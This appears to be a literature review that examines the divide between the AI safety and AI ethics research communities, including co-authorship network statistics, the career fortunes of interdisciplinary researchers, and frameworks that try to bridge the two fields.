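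The productivity penalty applied to scientists who combined distant fields in a single paper. Scientists who wrote separate papers in different fields published more than others. Ines, with her two separate papers, might therefore lose no productivity, but she would be more likely to lose some if she tried to build one test that served both groups. Leahey and colleagues also found almost no penalty in fields where interdisciplinary work was already common, such as the life sciences.

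Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded. They analysed 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, measuring how much of each proposal belonged to different fields and how far apart those fields were. According to Nature Asia, the result did not depend on the year, the main field or the number of fields involved.

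A lower success rate could mean that reviewers undervalue interdisciplinary proposals or that good ones are harder to write. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, points to reviewers trained in one discipline, who may be able to assess their own part of a proposal but be poorly equipped to judge how the applicants plan to combine the parts. This need not conflict with what Leahey and colleagues found at journals, where reviewers see the finished research and don't have to predict whether the combination will work.

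Sun and colleagues (2021, summarised in *Slow convergence* by Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) reported that interdisciplinary researchers had less impact at the start of their careers but won more grants and more money in the long run. They also held more central positions in collaboration networks. Only people who stay in research can have long-run success, so these findings may describe those who got through the difficult early years.

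Berkes and colleagues studied how many interdisciplinary researchers stay in research by following the publications of 154,021 people who earned a PhD in a biomedical field between 1970 and 2013. They scored each paper by the share of its references outside its main discipline, and each person by the median score of their papers from around the time of their dissertation. They treated a career as over when someone had published nothing for five years.

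Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing by year eight, whereas it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped sooner than the moderate group. Most researchers who stopped did so early in their careers, when they were looking for faculty jobs or approaching a tenure decision.

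Researchers who started out more interdisciplinary than average also narrowed their work, especially in the first few years after graduating, while the others broadened theirs. Berkes and colleagues think the narrowing may be a response to career pressure, but these researchers could also have moved on from their dissertation topics. Students of interdisciplinary advisers tended to do interdisciplinary work themselves, so when interdisciplinary researchers leave early, there may be fewer people to train the next generation.

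Poor work probably doesn't explain these departures. The more interdisciplinary a paper was, the less likely it was to fall into the bottom quarter for citations (11 or fewer). Leahey and colleagues had concluded that interdisciplinary scientists have more flops as well as more hits, but they inferred this from greater variation in citations to those scientists' papers, which a few very highly cited papers can produce without any extra flops.

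Some of the researchers who seemed to leave may have continued their careers elsewhere. Berkes and colleagues took publications from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, so someone who switched to publishing in computer science could appear to have stopped. People whose work already reached outside biomedicine were probably more likely to make such a move. Others may have taken good jobs at companies that seldom publish. This problem would be worse in a similar study of AI safety, since many safety researchers work in companies and post their results on forums.

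### Why the same position can help and hurt

Several of these results seem to contradict each other only because the researchers measured different kinds of success. The executives in Burt's study rated ideas without knowing who had proposed them, while Advogato's members rated people and could see which projects they had joined. Someone could do well on the first kind of rating and badly on the second.

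Citations and jobs also depend on different kinds of support. A few enthusiasts in each of several fields can give a paper many citations, even if everyone else ignores it. A job or grant usually requires most of one committee to agree, and a single sceptic may be enough to block an application. This would explain why interdisciplinary scientists can be widely cited and still struggle to get funding or stay employed.

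Go-betweens have to learn a second field and find collaborators before they publish work that others can cite, and hiring committees often decide in those same years. So a study that counts citations over a whole career will tend to find a benefit, while one that follows new graduates will tend to find a risk.

Hostility seems to change why go-betweens lose. Leahey and colleagues found a penalty from learning and coordination, which shrank as people worked together again. On Twitter, go-betweens seem to lose because they are associated with the other side, and more practice at sharing its news would hardly help. Advogato lies somewhere in between, since its members weren't hostile but still judged people by their connections. No study here compared friendly and hostile groups while keeping everything else the same, so hostility is a plausible but untested explanation for the difference.

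How well go-betweens do depends partly on their own behavior. *Not all bridges are equal* (2025) describes a finding that two researchers in identical network positions can differ greatly in their success at innovation, depending on whether they actively introduce and connect other people.

### What three accounts of the divide predict

Lack of contact may be the only reason safety and ethics researchers seldom write together. They train in different departments, attend different workshops and never learn that someone on the other side could help. If so, bridging researchers should have an advantage, as Burt's managers did. They would write somewhat fewer papers at first, in line with what Leahey and colleagues found, but both communities would welcome the results. Their advantage would shrink as more people made contacts of their own.

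Or each community may police its membership, so that members penalise a colleague for associating with the other side, regardless of what the colleague's work contains. Bridging researchers would then resemble the bipartisan Twitter users. The penalty would probably fall on people with visible ties, such as a joint paper or a signature on an open letter, and not on people who only read the other side's work. It would probably also be smaller for established researchers than for newcomers. But that difference wouldn't be enough to show policing, because it appeared on Advogato without any. It would also arise if members were unsure what a newcomer is good at.

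The communities may instead disagree in substance, about which harms are most urgent or what counts as evidence of them. The reception of bridging work would then probably depend on its content. Both sides could use a better method for testing models, but a paper arguing that one side's priorities are mistaken would draw criticism from that side no matter who wrote it. Impartiality would matter most in this case, as it did for the government bodies in health policy, but it would also be hardest to maintain because the disputed questions are the ones researchers most want answered.

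| Evidence | They lack contact | They police membership | They disagree in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception of bridging work | Both communities cite and use it. | The home community cites and invites the author less after a visible collaboration. | Both use shared methods, but arguments about priorities meet objections. |
| Who does best | People who make contacts before others do. | Senior researchers, and those who read both sides but publish with one. | People who work on problems both sides accept, or who stay neutral on the rest. |
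| Reviewers can't see who wrote a paper | Little changes. | Most of the penalty disappears. | The objections remain. |
| A workshop introduces the two communities | New collaborations form and continue, and brokers become less necessary. | People talk in private but avoid publishing together. | People collaborate on agreed problems and stay apart on the others. |
| Early careers | Productivity dips, then recovers with practice. | Newcomers pick a side or leave. | Newcomers move towards uncontroversial topics or take a position. |

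Anonymous review would best distinguish the three accounts, because it hides a researcher's associations but not the argument. It would work less well in a small field, where reviewers can often guess the author. A shortage of brokers fits all three accounts equally well, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

The careers of famous bridging researchers are also a weak test. If Berkes and colleagues are right about biomedicine, many of the people whose careers suffered most from crossing fields stopped publishing within a decade, so a list of bridging researchers made today would leave them out. A better test would follow everyone who published in both safety and ethics in a given year, including those who later chose one side or left research.

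## How many researchers connect the two communities, and how much depends on them?

The main attempt to map the ties between AI safety and AI ethics is a co-authorship study that Roytburg and Miller posted online in December 2025 and presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They conclude that exchange between the communities is "critically dependent on a few central individuals". Their data clearly show that most researchers write with people on their own side, but the evidence for dependence on a few individuals is much weaker. By their count, about half of the researchers with more than one paper have worked on topics from both sides.

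### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The databases did not yet include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because nobody has reviewed them and partly because many later appear at a conference and would have been counted twice. The study therefore misses work that safety researchers publish only on forums or their own websites.

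Roytburg and Miller searched for relevant papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords drawn from surveys of the two fields, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. They tested the keywords on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. So they had a language model filter the results by reading each title and abstract and deciding whether the paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In a sample of 120 decisions, the model agreed with one human judge on 109 and with another on 113, about as often as the judges agreed with each other. All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so this check could not reveal relevant papers that the keywords had missed.

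Roytburg and Miller then used the same keywords to label the remaining papers. Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety keywords. A paper that mentions jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), red teaming and gender bias matches two safety keywords and one ethics keyword, so it scores 2/3. Papers that scored 1 were labelled "pure safety" (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 "pure ethics" (2,959), and those in between "mixed" (609). Roytburg and Miller labelled each author in the same way, from the combined scores of that author's papers.

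The labels are rough because the language model removed irrelevant papers but did not correct the keyword matches in those it kept. A fairness paper counts as mixed if its abstract mentions "validation", which is on the safety list. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a paper that uses the longer phrase probably matches both.

The safety list also covers much more than preventing catastrophe. Alongside existential risk and loss of control, it includes robustness, interpretability, testing and formal verification. The ethics list includes hate speech, deepfakes and copyright. A third of the 6,442 papers came from language-processing conferences and about a fifth from FAccT and AIES combined. Like Silva and Oduro's counts, these labels reflect topics, not community membership, so the separation the study measures could be larger or smaller than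 the separation between the two communities.

Roytburg and Miller limited their author network to people who wrote at least two of the 6,442 papers, because the full network was too sparse to analyse. This left 4,564 people, or 22% of all the authors, and excluded anyone who wrote one safety or ethics paper and then moved to other topics.

### How often co-authors cross the divide

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the links in this network join two authors in the same community, which is their measure of homophily. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% connect to another safety author, compared with 68.2% for ethics.

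The 83.1% can't refer only to collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, although Roytburg and Miller describe it that way. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would count towards both authors' scores and make at least one of them mixed. Every line across the divide therefore has a mixed author on at least one end, and a network of pure authors alone would have a homophily of 100%. The figures make sense if Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to whichever side they leaned towards. If 16.9% of lines cross the divide, the percentages for the two communities imply that 46.9% join two safety authors and 36.2% join two ethics authors, and these three shares add up to 100%.

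In Roytburg and Miller's network, 83.1% of co-authorship links join two people on the same side, well above what chance would produce. Safety authors account for about 55% of the ends of these links and ethics authors for 45%, so if people chose co-authors without regard to side, about 0.55² + 0.45², or 51%, of links would join two people on the same side. In *Closing the Gap*, the newsletter writer bradleclerc compares the 83.1% with a study of Brazilian science in which 64.8% of collaborations stayed within one discipline, and takes the difference as a sign of how unusual the AI divide is. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because chance produces fewer within-group collaborations when there are more groups. With ten disciplines of equal size, only about 10% of collaborations would stay within one by chance, so 64.8% could reflect a stronger preference for one's own group than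 83.1% does with two groups.

Roytburg and Miller made this comparison more carefully with two null models, running each 1,000 times. In the label shuffle, every line stays in place, but the computer randomly reassigns the labels "safety" and "ethics". This preserves the research groups and the prolific professors, and removes only the link between a person's position in the network and their field. In the degree-preserving rewire, people keep their labels and their number of co-authors (their degree), but the computer changes who those co-authors are. For example, if Ines is linked to Omar and Jo to Lena, it might link Ines to Lena and Jo to Omar instead. Enough of these swaps break up the original research groups. The real network's homophily was significantly higher than that of either null model.

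Neither model accounts for co-authors getting their labels partly from the same paper. Suppose two people have two papers each, one of them written together, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If the joint paper is about safety, a second safety paper puts an author on the safety side, and an ethics paper leaves them tied. If another coin toss settles ties, each author has a three-in-four chance of landing on the safety side. The chance that both land on the same side is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, although neither prefers colleagues from their own field. Shuffling the authors' labels would give 50%. Part of the gap between 51% and 83.1% must come from this overlap. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' labels would show how much.

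Large teams also strongly influence the result. A paper with 20 authors in the network produces 190 lines, while a paper with three produces 3. If papers with many authors tend to be about one field, a few dozen of them could raise homophily even if people in small teams collaborate across the two fields fairly often.

These problems probably make the divide look wider than it is, while random errors in the labels would make it look narrower. The problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference from chance. Roytburg and Miller's second network offers some evidence for this, because it avoids the problem of shared labels. Its points are papers, each with its own keywords, and a line joins any two papers that share an author. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, against roughly 52% if authors moved between topics at random. Authors do tend to stay with one side's topics, but more than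 a quarter of the lines join a safety paper to an ethics paper.

### Does everything depend on a few people?

To measure how much the communities rely on brokers, Roytburg and Miller ranked authors by number of co-authors and calculated what share of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors ran through those at the top. The top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the paths, and the top 5%, about 228 people, were on 88.1%. In the abstract, they describe this result as 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of bridging connections, but the figures in their results table are for authors.

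A path counts toward the 58.0% if it includes at least one member of the top 1%, so the figure does not necessarily show extreme dependence on that group. A five-step path has four people between its ends. If each had a one-in-five chance of belonging to the group, about 59% of such paths would include at least one member.

The null models show that most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. The top 1% were on about 58% of the paths in the real network, compared with 38.3% in the rewired networks, which preserve only the number of co-authors, and 52.9% with shuffled labels, which keep the real research groups. So the unequal number of co-authors can account for about 38 of the 58 percentage points, and the way researchers cluster into groups for about 15 more. Only the remaining 5 points depend on which people work on safety and which on ethics. For the top 5%, the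 real and shuffled labels differ by less than 2 points. Both differences are statistically significant but small. A few well-connected people would dominate the paths between almost any two sets of authors in this network, including sets chosen at random.

Many of these well-connected people may not be brokers between the communities. Suppose Lena runs a large alignment lab and has written papers with Ines but with nobody in ethics. The shortest path from each of Lena's students to a fairness researcher still goes through Lena and then Ines. Ines connects the communities, but she has only a handful of co-authors, so a ranking by number of co-authors would include Lena in the top 1% and place Ines far outside it.

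Roytburg and Miller also removed the 200 best-connected authors, recalculating the shares after every 50 removals. The table gives the percentage of safety–ethics paths that ran through each group in the real network and in the two null models.

| Authors removed | Top 1%: real | Top 1%: shuffled | Top 1%: rewired | Top 5%: real | Top 5%: shuffled | Top 5%: rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
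| 0 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 63.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 44.2 |
| 150 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 28.9 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 18.3 |

They treat the fall to 0.0% after 100 removals as evidence that the connection between the fields is extremely fragile. It is better explained by arithmetic. The top 1% contained about 46 people, so after the 100 best-connected authors had gone, nobody from that group was left to be on a path. The same happened in both null models. (The 13.2% that remained after 50 removals suggests that the ranking behind the top 1% differed slightly from the one behind the removals.)

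Paths between safety and ethics authors still existed without the top 1% of bridge authors, because the top 5% were on 81.8% of those paths. Readers can therefore easily read too much into bradleclerc's statement that connectivity between the two communities "drops to zero" without the top 1%.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that connectivity fell far faster than in the null models is true only of the top 1% in the first round of removals. In that round, the share of the top 1% fell by 45 points, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 35 in the rewired networks, but what remained was not significantly different from the result with shuffled labels. Over all 200 removals, the share of the top 5% fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 in the rewired networks.

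These percentages don't show how many paths survived. If Ines connected 100 pairs of researchers and then left, her share of the paths would fall to zero. All 100 pairs would still be connected if a colleague also linked them, but none would be if she had been the only link. A test of fragility has to count the pairs that can still reach each other and measure how much longer their paths have become.

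Homophily figures give a rough idea of how much the ties between the fields depend on well-connected people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, nearly 9% of the network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of ties that cross between the fields fell from 16.9% to 9.3%. Well-connected authors have more than their share of these ties, and losing them all at once would seriously weaken the connection. But hundreds of less prominent authors must also have such ties, or the share would have fallen much closer to zero.

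When Roytburg and Miller published the study in the conference proceedings in July 2026, they removed the statement in the abstract that collaboration across the fields "depends on a handful of critical brokers". They still make the same argument in the body of the paper.

### How far apart the two sides are

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors could reach each other within a given number of steps. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are two steps apart.

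| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise the result for five steps, where 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected at that distance, so an ethics author was, on average, slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to form many small groups with few ties to each other, so someone who wanted to bring AI researchers together might find as much to do within ethics as between ethics and safety.

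The figure of 21.5% also seems inconsistent with the rest of the table. Shuffling the labels changes which pairs count as safety–ethics pairs but not the network itself, so the result should equal the average for all pairs. That average is about 18.6% if the three rates for five steps are weighted by the numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors. The shuffle may have given some of the labels to mixed authors, who probably have more papers and co-authors than the others. If so, much of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% reflects how well connected mixed authors are. Using 18.6% as the comparison reduces the gap from 4.6 points to 1.7.

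The divide is clearest at short distances. Within three steps, a safety–ethics pair was a little over half as likely to be connected as the average pair from the same side. By seven steps, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Short distances matter more in practice because a researcher can ask a co-author for an introduction to one of that person's other co-authors, but someone five steps away is a stranger. Roytburg and Miller found a similar pattern when they counted frequent co-authors as closer than people who had written only one paper together. The average path across the divide was about as long as the average path within each side, but distances across the divide were somewhat greater overall.

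### How many people work on both sides

Roytburg and Miller write much less about mixed authors, who have published on both safety and ethics, although counting them is the closest the data come to counting bridging researchers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51.0%) were mixed, 1,233 had written only on safety and 1,003 only on ethics. These figures are difficult to reconcile with bradleclerc's view that a researcher who tries to do both "basically doesn't exist".

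The 51.0% figure greatly overestimates how many people do substantive work in both fields. One stray keyword in one abstract is enough to classify an author as mixed, and people who publish more have more chances to use such a word. Among all 20,690 authors, most of whom had only one paper, 18.3% were mixed.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a stricter test. They had a language model read the full text of 3,536 papers and score each one from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Only 59 papers (1.7%) scored at least 3 on both, the threshold for "critical bridging". Of these, 38 came from their collection of safety papers and 21 from FAccT and AIES. In Roytburg and Miller's study, 9.5% of papers were mixed. The two collections differ, but papers that use both fields' vocabulary seem to be several times as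 common as papers that bring the fields' concerns together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results are also evidence of a divide, and they don't rely on co-authorship. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. The safety collection includes preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so the separation is not just a result of looking only at conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh place 95.4% of all the papers in a category they call disengagement, which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. But their scores can't show a refusal, because a paper on a narrow technical problem would fall in the same category if its authors had no reason to mention the other field.

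The figure of 59 is probably too low. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose to exclude work labelled sociotechnical safety, one of the most likely places to find bridging research. They checked by hand every paper that the model first classified as something other than disengaged, but only 100 of the several thousand it classified as disengaged. If one in every hundred of those were a bridging paper, the check could easily have found none, and the true total would be more than 50% higher. Such papers are also hard to judge. The researchers' own scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their judgments.

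Neither study measures how many bridging researchers there are. Doing so would require combining the two methods, by reading the papers of the 2,328 mixed authors and counting only the authors who had contributed something to each field. The number would surely be far below 2,328, but there is no good reason to think it would be as low as 46.

No independent team appears to have repeated the co-authorship analysis. Roytburg and Miller give an address for their code and filtered data in the proceedings version, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have also released their annotated collection. The most useful new test would be to remove every author who has co-authors on both sides, whatever their rank, and count how many safety–ethics pairs are still linked through chains of co-authors. Splitting the data by year would also help. Roytburg and Miller combine all six years (2020–2025) into one network,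 so their results can't show whether the communities are drifting apart or coming together.

### Brokers within AI safety

Links between safety and ethics are not the only ones that depend on well-connected individuals. Anna Thieser and another doctoral student at Columbia University built a co-authorship network from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its core, starting from landmark studies and checking their selection against experts' reading lists.

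The divide in this network is between universities and companies. Authors from each tend to form their own clusters, but more than 95% of all authors are connected, directly or through other authors. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation, yet they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Most of them had moved between a university and a company in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than the leading universities, because their researchers wrote more often with one another. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, the abstract of a related paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, describes people with "hybrid credentials" as connecting the academic and commercial worlds.

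The Columbia team also adjusted for papers with many authors by giving each tie less weight as the number of authors rises. Like Roytburg and Miller, they used co-authorship rather than citations. Thieser explains that citations are much more ambiguous, since researchers cite work they reject as well as work they admire, and that the team wanted to study collaboration rather than influence.

Some of the link they found between changing jobs and being central may come only from publishing a lot, just as prolific authors are more likely to be mixed in Roytburg and Miller's data. A person with ten papers has more chances to show two affiliations than a person with one, and also has more co-authors and therefore higher betweenness. The sample is also small, and fellowship programmes make affiliations hard to interpret. Many borrow mentors from universities and companies, and a fellow may list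 the university where they are studying, so some work from nonprofits could appear to come from universities. The team published the network as a draft and asked safety researchers to point out missing papers.

Brokers between universities and companies may look just like brokers between safety and ethics in a network, but they don't have to learn a second field. A safety researcher who moves from a university to a company can keep working on the same problems, and may have ordinary career reasons to move, such as a better salary or access to larger models.

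## What do bridging researchers work on?

Bridging researchers must either find a problem that both the AI safety and AI ethics communities care about or show that problems the two treat as separate are connected. Some bridging papers mainly present each community's concerns as reasonable to the other. Others borrow methods or propose ideas that are new to both. Burt's four levels of brokerage (raising awareness, transferring a practice, drawing an analogy and synthesis) offer a rough way to compare these papers.

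### Joining near-term and long-term concerns

Early bridging papers described the divide as one between near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that their dispute was not the best focus of attention. Baum proposed a different dividing line, between people who develop AI for intellectual reasons and people who develop it to benefit society.

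Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also described two seemingly separate communities. One focused on immediate issues, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other on less certain ones, such as the risks of AI with broad superhuman capabilities. They argued that seeing the two sets of issues as entirely disconnected was a mistake, and that researchers who focused on one had good reasons to take the other seriously. Both papers fit Burt's simplest level, raising awareness.

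In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) accepted that researchers had different priorities, but argued that "near-term" and "long-term" described those differences badly. They split the distinction into four dimensions. A summary of their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* attributes the differences mainly to timescale, AI capabilities, and deeper disagreements about values and facts. The summary also counts lasting effects on race relations and the balance of power as long-term issues. A crude policing tool that a city uses today could have such effects, so a researcher who studies it is working on both present technology and long-term issues. Clearer terms can help researchers notice when they already agree about priorities, though they can't settle real disagreements.

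Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, wanted the communities to cooperate on policy without settling their differences first. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher might both back a law that makes companies report serious AI incidents, one to get early warning of dangerous capabilities and the other to help injured people seek redress. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stix and Maas thought such agreements were urgent because AI policy was still flexible but might become harder to change as people settled on particular ways of seeing the problem.

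Stix and Maas acknowledged that this kind of agreement is a stopgap. It suits cases where action is urgent and agreement on principles is a long way off, so anyone who thinks AI policy can wait has less reason to accept it. It can also be so vague that it changes nothing. Everyone can agree that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" without any developer having to do anything differently. The proposal deliberately lets each side keep its own theory rather than combining the two. It could still bring people together in ways that a co-authorship network would miss, because people can campaign for a law together without writing a paper together.

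### Testing more than the model

Research on sociotechnical safety asks where harm comes from more than when it will happen. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that tests of a model alone can't establish whether it is safe, because the same capability can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Their framework has three layers:

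- Capability evaluation tests the model and its technical parts, such as training data and filters.
- Human interaction evaluation studies what happens when people use the system.
- Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on society, the economy and the environment.

They trace misinformation through all three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a model's outputs are false. Some tests check the model's statements against sources such as Wikipedia. TruthfulQA measures how likely a model is to repeat falsehoods it has learned from human writing. But false outputs aren't always harmful, since hardly anyone will believe a video of a cat scuba diving. Evaluators therefore also need to know how credible an output looks, and automated realism scores have often matched human judgments poorly.

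Experiments at the human interaction layer test whether people can recognise AI-generated material and whether it changes what they believe or do. They can also reveal problems with a remedy. For example, when a platform labels some items as fake, people may become more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones. Tests of the model could not detect this effect, because the model's outputs are the same with or without the labels.

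At the systemic layer, researchers can track whether public trust in the news is falling or how much false synthetic material is circulating. They can get some guidance from research on other technologies, such as studies that link digital media use to lower trust in political institutions. All three layers can matter in a single incident. In May 2023, a realistic AI-generated image spread on Twitter, several news outlets believed it and reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the American stock market briefly fell.

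Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and three-quarters dealt only with text. Four covered audio and none covered video. The figures are now old, but they point to a weakness in both communities' work. Ethics researchers had produced many tests of bias, but a test that finds stereotypes in a model's output is also a capability test and doesn't measure what happens to the people the model stereotypes.

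Weidinger and colleagues say their approach can cover the risks that concern both the AI safety and AI ethics communities, and so help the two coordinate their work. Part of this claimed synthesis only lists topics together. Their list of harms includes stereotypes, cyberattacks and instructions for making a biological weapon, but a team could work on any one of these without talking to teams working on the others.

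The layers do more, because researchers can use them to ask the same questions about every harm. A safety team worried about biological weapons could test what relevant information a model can provide, then test whether novices get further with the model than with a search engine. The second test would benefit from the experience of researchers who study how people use technology. Drawing on that experience is an example of Burt's second level, the transfer of a practice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label language data, has since taken up the three layers too.

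The framework fits some safety concerns less well. Its detailed entries on human autonomy include manipulation, overreliance and deepfakes made without consent, but not a system that resists its overseers. Weidinger and colleagues also say that researchers can measure harm to society only after a system is in use, and they suggest using forecasts before then. For an irreversible catastrophe, all the useful evidence would have to come from forecasts and the framework's lower layers.

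### Who decides what is safe?

Weidinger and colleagues credit several researchers with identifying a "sociotechnical gap", the gap left when people judge a system's safety only by its technical parts. Among them are Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who wrote the 2023 article *AI safety on whose terms?* A test can measure how often a model makes an error, but people still have to decide whether the error matters and what error rate is acceptable.

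Weidinger and colleagues find such decisions at every stage of an evaluation. Someone who measures social bias by checking which jobs a model associates with women is assuming where the harm lies. The acceptable level of error depends on the use, and may be higher for a creative writing tool than for a news service. They argue that these thresholds should come from a legitimate source, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair process that includes the people affected.

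Including people in an evaluation does not always benefit them. To check whether a system works equally well for everyone, evaluators may have to record ethnicity or sexual orientation, which can expose people to surveillance. Some communities may prefer not to be measured.

These questions came largely from work on social harms, but they apply equally to catastrophic risk. If a company decides that a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable, it has decided for everyone who would suffer from it. A safety researcher who thinks extinction matters more than bias still has to say who may accept a risk of extinction on other people's behalf.

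### Borrowing from safety engineering

Much sociotechnical work relies on a third field, system safety, in which engineers study accidents in systems that combine software, machines and people. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) used their ideas to criticise the first full International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a few days earlier.

Dobbe mainly criticizes the report for confusing safety with reliability. A single part can be reliable, such as a model that rarely gives a wrong answer, but safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, rules and surroundings. A very accurate face recognition system is reliable, but a government could use it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

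Dobbe then argues that general-purpose AI makes safety especially hard to establish. Engineers can't say which behaviour is safe until they know where and how people will use a system, and a general-purpose model has no settled use. Its developers also don't fully understand how it works. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler systems built for one purpose would better serve many safety-critical settings.

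The forecasting example has limits, because pilots can notice a wrong forecast and have time to respond, whereas many safety researchers worry about models that hide their errors or behave well only during tests. Engineers designing safeguards around such a model would still need to know a lot about the model. Dobbe's argument is therefore a stronger case for studying the whole system than against technical research on its parts. It belongs mainly to Burt's second level, since it brings established engineering methods to a new field.

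Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, look for similar lessons in disasters. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs.) Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people working on it knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal and launched anyway.

Kroll and colleagues compare the shuttle explosion with the health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for treatment. The algorithm's developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they used the past cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. In both cases, people's own choices hid a risk from them. The comparison is an analogy, which is Burt's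 third level.

Yet the paper does not try to connect the two communities. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from AI and describe the safety community as closed to outside work. They also criticise practices common in ethics, including bias metrics and audits that look only at a model. A researcher can thus write about sociotechnical safety without trying to connect the two communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their study partly because they found it unclear what the term meant in practice and how such work differed from existing safety research.

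### How social harms could lead to an existential catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a more direct link between the two communities' concerns. In the usual picture of an existential catastrophe, humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential in what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "a single decisive event". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adds a second possibility, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society over time until it can no longer recover from a shock it might once have survived.

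Kasirzadeh compares the two paths using systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance spreads through connected parts.

| Stage | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. | Many AI systems cause separate, local harms. |
| Spread | The system reaches almost everything at once through the infrastructure it controls. | Each harm spreads through the institutions nearest to it. |
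| Growth | More resources make the system more capable, which helps it gain more resources. | The harms worsen one another, and society becomes less able to correct them. |
| Collapse | Nothing can stop the system. | A triggering event causes failures that society cannot reverse. |

A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the accumulative path. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. People could survive any one of these problems on its own.

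Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what is happening or whom to obey. Failures spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

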